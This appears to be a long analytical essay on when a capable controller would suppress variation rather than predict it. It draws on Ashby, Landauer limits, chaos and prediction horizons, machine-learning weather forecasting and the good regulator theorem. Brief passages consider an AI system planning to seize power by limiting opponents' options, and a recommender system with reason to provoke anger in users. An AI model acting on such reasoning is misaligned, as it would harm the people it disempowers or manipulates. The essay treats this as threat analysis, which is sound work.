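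Computing would help if the lamps depended on one another. Suppose the controller worked out from old records that the lamps come in groups of four, and that all the lamps in a group are always in the same state. The hall would then have only 25 bits of entropy, and one sensor per group, 25 in all, would be enough. This is what Ashby meant by finding constraints. But once the controller has found all the constraints, it still needs a sensor reading for every bit that remains.

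If the hall has a master switch that turns everything off, the controller can remove all 100 bits without any sensors. Hospital cleaners do much the same when they disinfect every surface without checking which ones are contaminated. A shortage of sensors could therefore give a system reason to suppress variety indiscriminately, even if it had unlimited computing power.

The master switch also turns off the lamps that people are reading by. To leave those on, the controller would again need information, this time about where the readers are. So a controller with few sensors can darken the whole hall much more easily than it can darken only the empty seats.

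For chaotic systems, the bound gives much the same minimum as the data-rate theorem, about 0.93 bits a year for the manager of the insect population. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends the approach to chaotic systems with many variables and uses it to reduce drag in a turbulent flow along a wall.

### The energy of bits and storms

The master switch erases the information about which lamps were on. Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, argued in 1961 that any operation of this kind, whose input one can't work out from its output, must produce heat. The minimum for erasing one bit is

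kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, give this as about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and estimate that present computers use about a billion times more. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid even the minimum, though in practice it would have to clear its memory at some point.

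Computing therefore has a lot of room to use less energy. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, a rate that would close a billionfold gap in about 60 years. Present designs may not get that far. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports that ordinary computer memory cells fail to reach Landauer's limit even with effectively unlimited time to erase a bit. Moving data is another obstacle. Colfescu and colleagues note that moving a unit of data across a chip takes ten to a hundred times as much energy as a calculation.

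Storms operate on a very different scale. Landsea's *How much energy does a hurricane release?* gives one figure for the heat released as water vapour condenses and a much smaller one for the energy of the winds. The forecasts in the table are by GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network, and GenCast, a later one that produces 50 forecasts at a time. The networks' developers have not published energy measurements, so the figures for both are rough lower limits by Colfescu and colleagues.

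| | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Erasing one bit in a present computer | About 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| One five-day GraphCast forecast | About 4,000 |
| Fifty five-day GenCast forecasts | About 1.1 million |
| Training GraphCast | About 10¹⁰ |
| Winds of a mature hurricane, per day | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Condensation in an average hurricane, per day | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ |

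In one second, a mature hurricane's winds generate enough energy for nearly 400 million GraphCast forecasts. A small, well-timed push might take far less energy than that to redirect a storm, but weakening the storm is much harder.

James Hlywiak and David Nolan simulated weakening hurricanes by cooling the sea that supplies their heat. SciTechDaily reports that even the largest area of cooling weakened the simulated storms by only 15%, and that it meant removing more than 100 times as much energy from the water as the United States used in 2019. That figure is the heat that would have to leave the surface water, and pumps that brought up cold water from below might use much less energy. The University of Miami's *Artificial ocean cooling to weaken hurricanes is futile, study finds* (2022) adds that the benefits would be minimal even with an unlimited ability to cool the sea.

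Better prediction can make suppression cheaper. *Cool shades for hurricanes* (Emanuel, 2008) considers a related proposal, cooling the sea by blocking sunlight. Cooling it by 1°C would take about a week, and by 2.5°C about a month. Nobody can forecast a hurricane's track that far ahead, so the project would have to shade a vast region of the tropical Atlantic, probably with undesirable consequences. If forecasters could predict the track a month ahead, the project could shade only the water in the storm's path. The same forecast would also help people on the coast prepare, so it would make responding cheaper too.

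### Upkeep, resistance and lost output

A simplified world usually drifts back towards variety unless someone maintains it. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) proved that to prevent such drift and hold a system in a steady condition, a feedback controller must acquire information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if the controller stopped.

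For example, suppose the wind blows an open gate shut, or a shut gate open, once an hour on average. If a controller wants the gate shut for a share p of the time, it needs at least

(2p − 1) × log₂(p / (1 − p)) bits per hour

Keeping the gate shut 90% of the time takes at least 2.5 bits of information an hour. Keeping it shut 99% of the time takes at least 6.5, and 99.9% takes at least 9.9, so the closer the controller gets to perfect uniformity, the more information it needs. If the gate is allowed to be open half the time, the controller needs no information, because the wind already produces that result. A controller meant to keep a system at least as varied as it would be without control may have nothing to maintain.

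If a latch let the wind move the gate only a tenth as often, all these figures would fall to a tenth. Spending more on the initial intervention can therefore reduce upkeep, as when the market town builds a better-insulated roof. The information is seldom the expensive part, though, since a few bits an hour cost almost nothing and the town has to pay for heating and repairs every winter.

Resistance is harder to estimate because it depends on what other people decide to do. More computing could help the controller anticipate their decisions, but they could use computers too.

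Lost output is what the variation would have produced if the controller had not suppressed it, such as the extra profit Oi's firm earned from a varying price.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how these costs interact. It is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let x be the share of variation that a regulator suppresses, and φ the share of the remaining variation that it foresees. If the regulator neither suppressed nor foresaw anything, disturbances would cost it 100. A disturbance it foresees costs only a tenth as much as one it doesn't, because the regulator can prepare. Suppression costs 20x², which rises faster and faster because the regulator starts with whatever is easiest to suppress. The total is

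Loss = (1 − x) · 100 · [(1 − φ) + 0.1φ] + 20x²

Suppressing a little more saves 100 · [(1 − φ) + 0.1φ] per unit of x and adds 40x per unit to the cost of suppression. The regulator should continue until the saving equals the added cost, or until it has suppressed everything.

| Share foreseen (φ) | Saving per unit suppressed | Best x if suppression costs 20x² | Best x if suppression costs 5x² |
|---|---|---|---|
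| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.475 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 1 |

If suppressing a fraction x of the variation adds 20x² to the loss, better foresight does not change the best choice until the regulator can foresee two-thirds of the variation. Beyond that point, the best amount of suppression falls quickly as foresight improves. With perfect foresight, the regulator should suppress a quarter of the variation, which gives a total loss of 8.75, compared with 10 for suppressing nothing and 20 for suppressing everything. The best amount reaches zero only if foresight is perfect and responding to foreseen disturbances adds nothing to the loss.

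The last column shows an opposing effect. A system that has become much better at prediction may also have become better at engineering, and so able to suppress variation with less loss. If suppression adds 5x² to the regulator's loss instead of 20x², the regulator should suppress all variation even with perfect foresight, for a total loss of 5.

Suppose that the same advances also cut the cost of responding to a foreseen disturbance from 0.1 to 0.025. With perfect foresight, the best x then returns to 0.25, its value before either cost fell, because it depends on the cost of responding relative to the cost of suppressing.

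The model favours suppression in one respect, because the first small amount costs almost nothing. Suppose suppression also loses output worth 10x, on top of the 20x² cost. With perfect foresight, each unit of suppression then saves 10 in responses and loses 10 in output, so the regulator should suppress nothing. The same holds if 20x² falls to 5x².

### The quantities that would decide

Which case applies to a real system depends on how quickly added capability lowers the cost of suppression compared with the cost of responding. Hurricane forecasts have become much cheaper while cooling an ocean remains impractical, so forecasting and preparing is the better choice for now.

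The comparison looks different for the system that recommends posts. It has to show each user something anyway, so showing a post that stirs up anger may take no more resources than showing any other, and suppression takes almost no extra resources from the start.

A second quantity is the share of variation that the system can't foresee, however much it computes. In the model, if φ can't rise above 0.9 and suppression costs 20x², the best x is 0.25 even when responding to foreseen disturbances costs nothing.

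How much the system values what suppression destroys may matter most. Lost output and side effects influence its decision only if they affect something it values. Even if the system ignored people's losses, their resistance would still make suppression harder, but only while they were able to resist.

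## What stays unpredictable however much computing is available

Chaos makes some of the weather, and perhaps some human behaviour, impossible for any forecaster to predict. How much stays unpredictable depends on how fast forecasting errors grow. A system that can foresee only 90% of what happens has more reason to suppress variation than one that can foresee everything.

### The prediction horizon

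Suppose that a forecaster's estimate of the present state is wrong by a small amount δ, and that the forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially at some rate λ, so the forecast stops being useful at the time T when

δ × e^(λT) = Δ

Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary ups and downs, a forecast beyond T is no better than knowing the long-run average.

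If errors double every 1.5 days, halving the starting error extends the horizon by 1.5 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely is about ten halvings, so it adds about 15 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 15. Adding a 90-day season would take 60 halvings, or measurements about a billion billion times more precise.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson call these logarithmic returns. They note that weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly, and guess that exponentially growing computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem.

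The formula also gives an argument for suppression, because the horizon is inversely proportional to λ but grows only with the logarithm of precision. If a controller halved the rate at which errors grow, a 15-day forecast would last 30 days. Instruments would have to be a thousand times more precise to achieve the same.

### Why computing cannot replace measurement

Many states of the atmosphere fit any set of weather readings. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that if observations can't show which of these states is the true one, nobody has any basis for saying which of the states they lead to will occur. A faster computer can trace more of the possibilities, and trace them more accurately, but it can't identify the real one.

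More computing improves predictions up to a point, since it reduces calculation errors and can combine today's readings with last week's to rule out some possible current states. After that, only new readings help.

Heninger and Johnson argue that measurement has limits too, because heat and quantum effects make very small quantities uncertain. If a forecaster knew a storm's position to within the width of an atom, and errors doubled every 1.5 days whatever their size, the error would still reach 1,000 km after about 80 days.

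### Lorenz's argument for a finite horizon

Even 80 days is probably far too generous, because small errors tend to grow faster than large ones. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains how Lorenz used this in a 1969 paper to argue for a much stricter limit. Errors in the position and strength of a large weather system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. Errors at each size spread to the next size up.

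Palmer uses the example of a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and forecasts well for seven days. Its observations are perfect, but it treats the air in each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes removes some of the resulting error, but adds only 3.5 days to the forecast if errors at the smaller scale grow twice as fast. The next halving adds 1.75 days. The table assumes that each halving takes eight times as much computing, because the model needs twice as many boxes in each horizontal direction and twice as many time steps.

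| Width of each box | Computing needed | Useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 | 7 days |
| 5 km | 8 times as much | 10.5 days |
| 2.5 km | 64 times | 12.25 days |
| About 300 m | About 33,000 times | 13.8 days |
| About 10 m | About a billion times | 13.99 days |
| Infinitely small | Unlimited | 14 days |

In the horizon formula, λ is a constant, so T grows without limit as δ shrinks. Lorenz's argument amounts to letting λ rise as the error gets smaller. For example, if λ = c/δᵃ, where c and a are positive numbers, the horizon becomes

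T = (Δᵃ − δᵃ) / (ac)

As the initial error δ approaches zero, the forecast horizon T approaches Δᵃ/(ac), which is finite. Lorenz's own model gave horizons of about an hour for single clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

The argument requires the small eddies to hold enough of the flow's energy, because the limit on prediction disappears if energy falls off too steeply as eddies get smaller. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it used equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasizing results for an energy distribution that doesn't suit those equations.

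Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, object that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps such a small disturbance before it can spread. Palmer, replying in *Butterfly effects*, calls their model plausible but says that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved Lorenz's limit. He adds that recent theory suggests large flows may be sensitive even to the motion of single molecules. Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025), in *Beyond chaos*, report that simulations support this extreme sensitivity, known as spontaneous stochasticity, but that nobody has yet observed its immediate effects in a laboratory flow.

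Palmer's 2024 article linked the question to an unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. AI systems have since solved that problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes a later proof for fluids with no outside force acting on them. Neither proof settles whether ordinary weather has a finite prediction horizon, since a flow that develops a singularity from one special starting state might still be predictable from most others.

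### Weather forecasts beyond 30 days

Forecasters have long put the limit for predicting a particular day's weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. At that rate, errors grow only sevenfold in two weeks, so by the horizon formula, better measurements would extend the limit. In later experiments with detailed physics-based models, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

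Vonich and Hakim tested the limit by searching for starting states from which GraphCast would have forecast the weather of 2020 correctly:

1. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere at the starting time.
2. They compared it with what the weather then did.
3. They calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the error, and adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it.
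4. They repeated this many times, beginning with two-day forecasts and lengthening them by three days at a time.

Across 732 starting times, the error after ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the search extended to 32 days. By a common standard, those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill until day 33. The improved starting states differed from the official ones by about as much as the usual error in estimates of the atmosphere.

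But Vonich and Hakim could find these states only because they knew what happened next. A forecaster working in real time would have no way to recognize them, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could. Some of the improvement also came from cancelling GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. (Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which accounts for some of the difference.)

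Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for at least a month, and that fast-growing small errors may affect them only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had suggested that errors in large-scale patterns may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales do.

### Whether neural networks reproduce fast error growth

GraphCast might be a poor guide to the atmosphere's limits if it leaves out the process that Lorenz described. Palmer reports a test by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who made the difference between two starting states a thousand times smaller than usual. The difference grew very quickly in physics-based models but not in Pangu-Weather.

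Newer networks, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, have a similar weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these networks with 50 forecasts each. Errors spread from small patterns to large ones, as they should, but the networks had difficulty reproducing the fast early growth of the smallest errors.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has four versions, which move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Run by itself, the 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days. But small errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, more like those in a physics-based model.

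Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to simulate the weather backwards in time. One could reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days into the past with useful accuracy. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, because friction smooths away differences and reversing it makes small errors grow rapidly. The networks seem to have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

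A smoother model of the atmosphere can help a forecaster. The network learns how small motions affect large ones on average, so it doesn't have to track the small motions and pick up their errors. Like the walker who ignores most of a forest, the forecaster can get some of the benefit of simplifying the world by using a simpler picture of it.

Slow error growth inside such a network is therefore weak evidence about the real horizon. But that slow growth doesn't fully explain Vonich and Hakim's result, because they compared their forecasts with the actual weather. If they are right, better measurements might eventually double the range of useful forecasts. Even the doubled range would be far too short for a system that depended on forecasting the weather a year ahead.

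### Predicting events and predicting statistics

Nobody can say today whether it will rain on a particular Saturday next spring, but weather records show how often it rains on spring Saturdays. Heninger and Johnson stress this difference between predicting an event and predicting statistics. In fairly simple chaotic systems, statistics can be predicted much further ahead than single events, and a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting them.

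They describe two exceptions. In some systems, the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time. Others can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start, as some lakes can stay either clear or murky for years. A forecaster who doesn't know which pattern the system will settle into can't rely on the averages for either.

Statistics are often enough to act on. Palmer describes how disaster relief agencies used to wait for an extreme event before sending food and medicine. Now they choose a threshold in advance and send supplies when the forecast probability passes it. If sending supplies costs £1 million and saves £5 million when a flood comes, the agency should act whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%, without needing to know whether the flood will happen.

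But statistics are worth less than foresight. Controlling the weather gives the walker a payoff of 100, which is 9 more than perfect foresight gives and 30 more than knowing only how often it rains.

### Chaos in human behaviour

Heninger and Johnson mainly dispute the idea that a superintelligence could do almost anything. They argue that even one with unlimited computing and memory, bound only by the laws of physics, would face low limits on how well it could do some tasks. Predicting people may be one of them. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly. If the brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect decisions, then no intelligence, however great, could predict everything people do.

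Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that it is unknown whether the brain does this. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. They also think this might protect people, since a system that can't predict how someone will respond is less able to control that person precisely and for long.

Several replies to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* accept the limits on prediction but doubt that they protect anyone. One commenter noted that human manipulators already do well without predicting their victims in detail. Another argued that an AI system could be far more capable than people without being omniscient. A system that could do the work of 10 trillion clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would be enormously powerful but still couldn't forecast one person's exact thoughts a few days ahead.

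Such a system could also look for the kind of plan mentioned earlier, which works without predicting unpredictable things. Chess players do this when they choose a move that is good against every reply. People also make such plans easier because they correct their own course, so results can be quite predictable even when the details are chaotic. Nobody can predict every step a commuter will take to work, but if one street is closed, the commuter takes another and most days arrives on time.

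The limits on predicting people could also make them worse off. The recommender system described earlier couldn't predict what calm users wanted to read, which gave it a reason to make them angry. If chaos keeps part of people's behaviour unpredictable, extra computing can't fully remove that reason.

### Processes with no shortcut

Chaos makes prediction difficult because of what the forecaster can't measure. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, described a different obstacle, which he called computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to work through its steps.

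The two obstacles can occur separately. If r = 4 in the formula for the insect population, the population is chaotic, but there is a shortcut. Choose an angle θ so that sin²θ is the population now. The population n years later is then

sin²(2ⁿ × θ)

One calculation gives the population in a thousand years, skipping the 999 years in between. But any error in θ doubles every year, so the shortcut doesn't let us predict any further ahead. A computer program can be hard to predict even when someone knows its code and data exactly, because there may be no way to learn what it will print after a billion steps except by running it for a billion steps.

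Abundant computing helps much more with irreducibility than with chaos. A machine that runs a thousand times faster than a process can work through a day's worth of its steps in about a minute and a half. It has no such advantage over another machine of the same speed, so a superintelligence might find a rival AI system hard to predict even with a perfect copy of the rival's code.

### People who react to predictions

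A forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but that for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, the candidate loses 0.2 points because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60% then produces a vote of 58%. The forecaster can allow for this by publishing the number p that satisfies

p = 60 − 0.2 × (p − 50)

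The solution is about 58.3%, so a forecast of 58.3% comes true. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a number exists whenever the vote changes smoothly with the forecast.

A forecaster can't correctly announce what someone will do if that person is determined to prove the forecast wrong. If the person turns right on hearing "you will turn left" and left on hearing "you will turn right", both announcements are false, and more computing can't change that. The forecaster could keep the prediction secret, but acting on it may reveal it. If a company quietly buys land because it expects a town to grow, the town's landowners will soon ask for higher prices.

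Randomizing works even against secret predictions. If someone tosses a coin to decide which hand to hide a pebble in, a guesser who can't predict the coin will be right half the time, however intelligent the guesser is. But when one choice is better than the other, randomizing means sometimes taking the worse one, so people have little reason to do it unless someone is trying to outguess them. People may therefore be easier to predict for a system they trust than for one they fear.

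### How well AI systems forecast human affairs

Questions about elections, wars and prices involve all of these difficulties. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with people on such questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

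In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for an elite group of human forecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, where lower is better. If the trend up to then continued, language models would match the human forecasters around November 2026. The models have improved a great deal since the report, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

If AI systems matched the best human forecasters, that would not show how close either is to the limit of what can be predicted. A score of 0.081 is about what someone would get by giving a 91% chance to the likelier outcome on every question and being right 91% of the time. Some of the remaining error may come from chaos, and some from facts the forecaster could have found out. Better AI systems will reduce only the second kind of error.

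### Acting beyond the horizon

Foresight can't replace suppression beyond the prediction horizon, but that limit matters only when a decision has to be made before a reliable forecast is available. A walker can wait until leaving the house to decide whether to take an umbrella. A town that needs two days to hire awnings can rely on a forecast that is good for a week. But cooling the sea in a hurricane's path has to start before anyone knows where the path will be.

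If a decision comes too early for a forecast, people may be able to postpone it. For example, a town that keeps its own awnings in a shed needs an hour's warning instead of two days'. This makes existing forecasts more useful without improving them or changing the weather.

A plan that works in any weather can also reduce the advantage of controlling the weather. Suppose the walker has to choose in January what to carry on a day in June, and can buy a light waterproof jacket that gives a payoff of 85 whether it rains or not. The jacket reduces the advantage of control over the best available choice from 30 to 15. Feedback and steering can reduce it further when errors are easy to correct as they appear.

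Suppression is most attractive when a decision must be made early, no single plan suits every outcome, and a mistake is hard to correct. A system planning to seize power might be in that position. Its opponents could react unpredictably, and one failure might end the attempt, so it would have a reason to limit their options before it acts.

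## What the good regulator theorem implies for the choice

The good regulator theorem, published in 1970, proves less than it is often cited for. Writers on control and the brain often cite it for the claim that anything good at regulating a system must be a model of it. That claim seems to favour prediction, since a regulator with a good enough model could leave the system alone. But it could also favour suppressing the system's variety, because a simpler system needs only a simpler model.

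### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that the designer of a regulator has to build a model. Engineers were already modelling things as different as air traffic around New York and the hormones of pregnant sheep, but only because they thought a model might help. Conant and Ashby added that the brain must model its environment because it regulates an animal's survival.

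Their proof concerns a situation much like Ashby's clock game. A system is in some state s, and each state has a fixed probability. A regulator sees the state and chooses a response r, possibly at random. The state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if no other way of choosing responses would give the outcomes a lower entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule

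r = h(s)

which assigns one response to each state. "Simplest" means only that the regulator doesn't randomize unnecessarily. The proof takes two steps:

1. **Each state leads to one outcome.** Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. It could then shift some probability from whichever outcome is less likely overall to the more likely one. This makes the probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator can't have been optimal.
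2. **Each state needs only one response.** An optimal regulator might still choose at random among responses that all lead to the same outcome. If it settles on one of them and drops the others, the outcomes stay exactly as they were.

Conant and Ashby call the rule h a model because the regulator's responses are then the system's states "as seen through a mapping". They knew that "model" was a broad term, and their own examples range from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that is accurate only about which stations connect. Like that map, h can leave out nearly everything about the system and still be a model in their sense.

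### An example with four states

Suppose a system has four equally likely states s, numbered 0 to 3, and the regulator can choose any response r from 0 to 3. The outcome is (s + r) mod 4, the remainder when s + r is divided by 4. The table gives a rule that works in each of three cases.

| System's state | Response if all four outcomes matter | Response if only odd or even matters | Response if the system is confined to state 2 |
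|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | – |

If all four outcomes matter, the regulator can make the outcome 0 every time, but by the law of requisite variety it needs four responses. Anyone who saw the response could work out the state, so the response carries all 2 bits of information about the system.

Randomizing would make regulation worse here. If the regulator tossed a coin in state 1 to choose between responses 3 and 0, the outcome would be 0 with probability 7/8 and 1 with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of about 0.54 bits. The entropy is zero if the regulator always chooses response 3 in that state.

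If the outcome only has to be even, two responses are enough. The rule now carries one bit, because the response shows only whether the state is odd or even. In state 1, the regulator could also toss a coin between responses 1 and 3, since both give an even outcome. That regulator would be optimal but, in Conant and Ashby's terms, unnecessarily complex.

If something confines the system to state 2, the regulator can give response 2 every time. Its rule carries no information, but the outcome is always 0, as it was for the regulator with four responses. The theorem applies to both regulators and gives no reason to prefer either.

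### Responding to errors and responding to causes

Conant and Ashby distinguish error-controlled regulation, which works by feedback, from cause-controlled regulation, in which the regulator gets its information from the disturbance itself.

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" gives the example of a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but this error-controlled reflex can act only after the blood has cooled. If someone drives ice-cold air past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling first, because the skin senses the cold and the body reacts before the blood can cool. The error-controlled reflex is only a reserve.

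Conant and Ashby consider error control "demonstrably inferior" because it always leaves some variation in the outcomes. Cause control can in principle leave none, even while the disturbances continue. The wind around the cow is as cold and changeable as before. In the four-state example, the system still moves among all its states, with an entropy of 2 bits, while the outcome stays at 0. This is the best support the paper offers for the view that foresight can replace suppression, although the prediction horizon and the regulator's available responses still limit what foresight can achieve.

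Feedback can do better than this contrast suggests if the controller has a suitable model. Wonham (2018) explains in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that error feedback alone can only make the final error small, but adding a model of whatever generates the signal can reduce that error to exactly zero.

Suppose a cold spell would leave an unheated room 5°C too cold. A heater that supplies 4°C of warming for each degree of error settles with the room 1°C too cold, because it would switch off if the error disappeared. Now suppose the heater instead uses an integrator, a component that adds up past errors. Each minute it increases the warming by half of the current error, so the error halves every minute, from 5°C to 2.5°C, then 1.25°C, and so on. Once the error is gone, the warming stays constant, like the cold it offsets. In this sense the integrator contains a model of a constant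 disturbance.

The room was still too cold for several minutes, so Wonham's result doesn't contradict Conant and Ashby's. If the weather kept changing in ways the model didn't cover, there would always be a new error to correct. But for disturbances that the model covers, a feedback controller can come very close to cause control without detecting the cause. Wonham also proved a converse, that for a broad class of systems a controller needs both error feedback and an internal model to keep regulating perfectly when the details of the system change. Steering therefore needs some modelling too, though possibly no more than an integrator.

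### Criticisms of the theorem

In a 2016 blog post, the mathematician John Baez complained that Conant and Ashby's paper doesn't clearly state its assumptions and conclusions. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, in a 2021 post, thought its title badly misleading. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that Conant and Ashby did not prove what their title claims, since the proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex.

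The proof also contains little that resembles modelling. It assumes that the regulator sees the system's exact state, so the regulator never has to work anything out. The rule h may also give the same response in every state, as in the last column of the table. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models*, and don't accept a rule without randomness as meaningful evidence of a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

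Another objection is that outcomes can have low entropy without being good. In the discussion of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a commenter pointed out that a bad thermostat could hold a room at 40°C as steadily as a good one holds it at 25°C. In the four-state example, a regulator that always produced outcome 3 would be as optimal as one that always produced 0, even if outcome 3 were a disaster. Conant and Ashby mention other standards of success, such as whether the outcome belongs to a set of good ones, but their proof uses entropy.

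A regulator judged by entropy has a reason to homogenize, because entropy is lower when different situations end alike. Suppose that a regulator always produces outcome 1 on weekdays and outcome 2 at weekends. The entropy is zero for weekdays alone and for weekends alone, but positive for the week as a whole. A regulator that minimizes entropy over the week would remove the difference if it could, while one that maximizes its payoff would keep it if outcome 2 were better only at weekends. A theorem about minimizing entropy therefore assumes a preference for sameness, so it can't show that capable systems would have one.

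### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth replaced entropy with expected payoff and let the regulator see only some evidence about the system's state. He showed that the best regulator, if it doesn't vary its choices unnecessarily, bases them only on the probabilities of the states given that evidence. For example, it would make the same preparations for any two sets of weather readings that imply the same chances of rain, wind and frost.

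*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this to regulators that minimize entropy, a case Wentworth had left open. It also stresses that these results concern only behaviour. The regulator has to act as if it had calculated the probabilities, but it might look up its response in a long table instead.

Wentworth added a delay to show when a regulator has to store a model. The regulator receives some evidence and can keep only a summary of it. It later receives its task and must act using the summary. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that always allows the best action contains only the probabilities of the system's states.

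For example, suppose an official in the market town studies the weather data on Thursday and leaves a note for a colleague on duty on Saturday. If the only possible event is the market, the official need only write whether the chance of rain is high enough to justify awnings. But if the event could be anything from a concert to a wedding, and the threshold for putting up awnings could be any chance of rain, the official has to write down the chance itself. This is because for any two different chances, there is some event at which one justifies awnings and the other doesn't. The official can still leave out the pressure readings behind the forecast.

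A regulator with one fixed job can therefore work with very little information about the world, while one that might be given any job needs much more. If the square had a roof and no event depended on the weather outside, the note could be blank.

### Models that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues take a different approach, in which every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial. They consider an agent and its environment together, and choose which of their joint states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some of these states form a group that the pair never leaves once inside. For each state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in the group, and treat the list as what the agent "believes".

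For example, suppose a thermostat switches a heater off at 21°C and on at 19°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. The room warms by 1°C each minute when the heater is on and cools by 1°C each minute when it is off.

| Heater | Room now | Room a minute later | Heater then |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19°C | 20°C | On |
| On | 20°C | 21°C | Off |
| Off | 21°C | 20°C | Off |
| Off | 20°C | 19°C | On |

The four combinations in the first two columns lead only to one another, so they form a group of the required kind. An observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20°C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21°C. These beliefs change as they should. If the room is at 19 or 20°C and the heater runs for a minute, it must then be at 20 or 21°C. A reading of 21°C switches the heater off, and the corresponding belief, that the room is at 20 or 21°C, is true.

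Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any good regulator in this way. The interpretation depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is, and which group of states to use.

Virgo and colleagues' example of a trivial model is a doorstop, which holds a door open just by being there. It has only one state, so any belief an observer attributes to it never changes. At the other extreme, a detective questions witnesses, rules out suspects, and changes beliefs with each clue. Because the trivial cases exist, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that the designer of a regulator should always start by building a model.

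Like the doorstop, the roof over the market square does its job without sensing anything. It keeps people dry, and an observer could attribute to it a permanent belief that the weather will be something it can withstand. A crew that watches the sky and puts up awnings is more like the detective. Both count as good regulators with models, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between suppressing variation and responding to it.

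### World models in general agents

A more demanding result applies to agents that can pursue many different goals. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can take on any goal from a large family, including goals that require up to n steps in sequence. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so a perfect agent has δ = 0. They proved that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to actions. If an action in some state has probability P of leading to some other state, one can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

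√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

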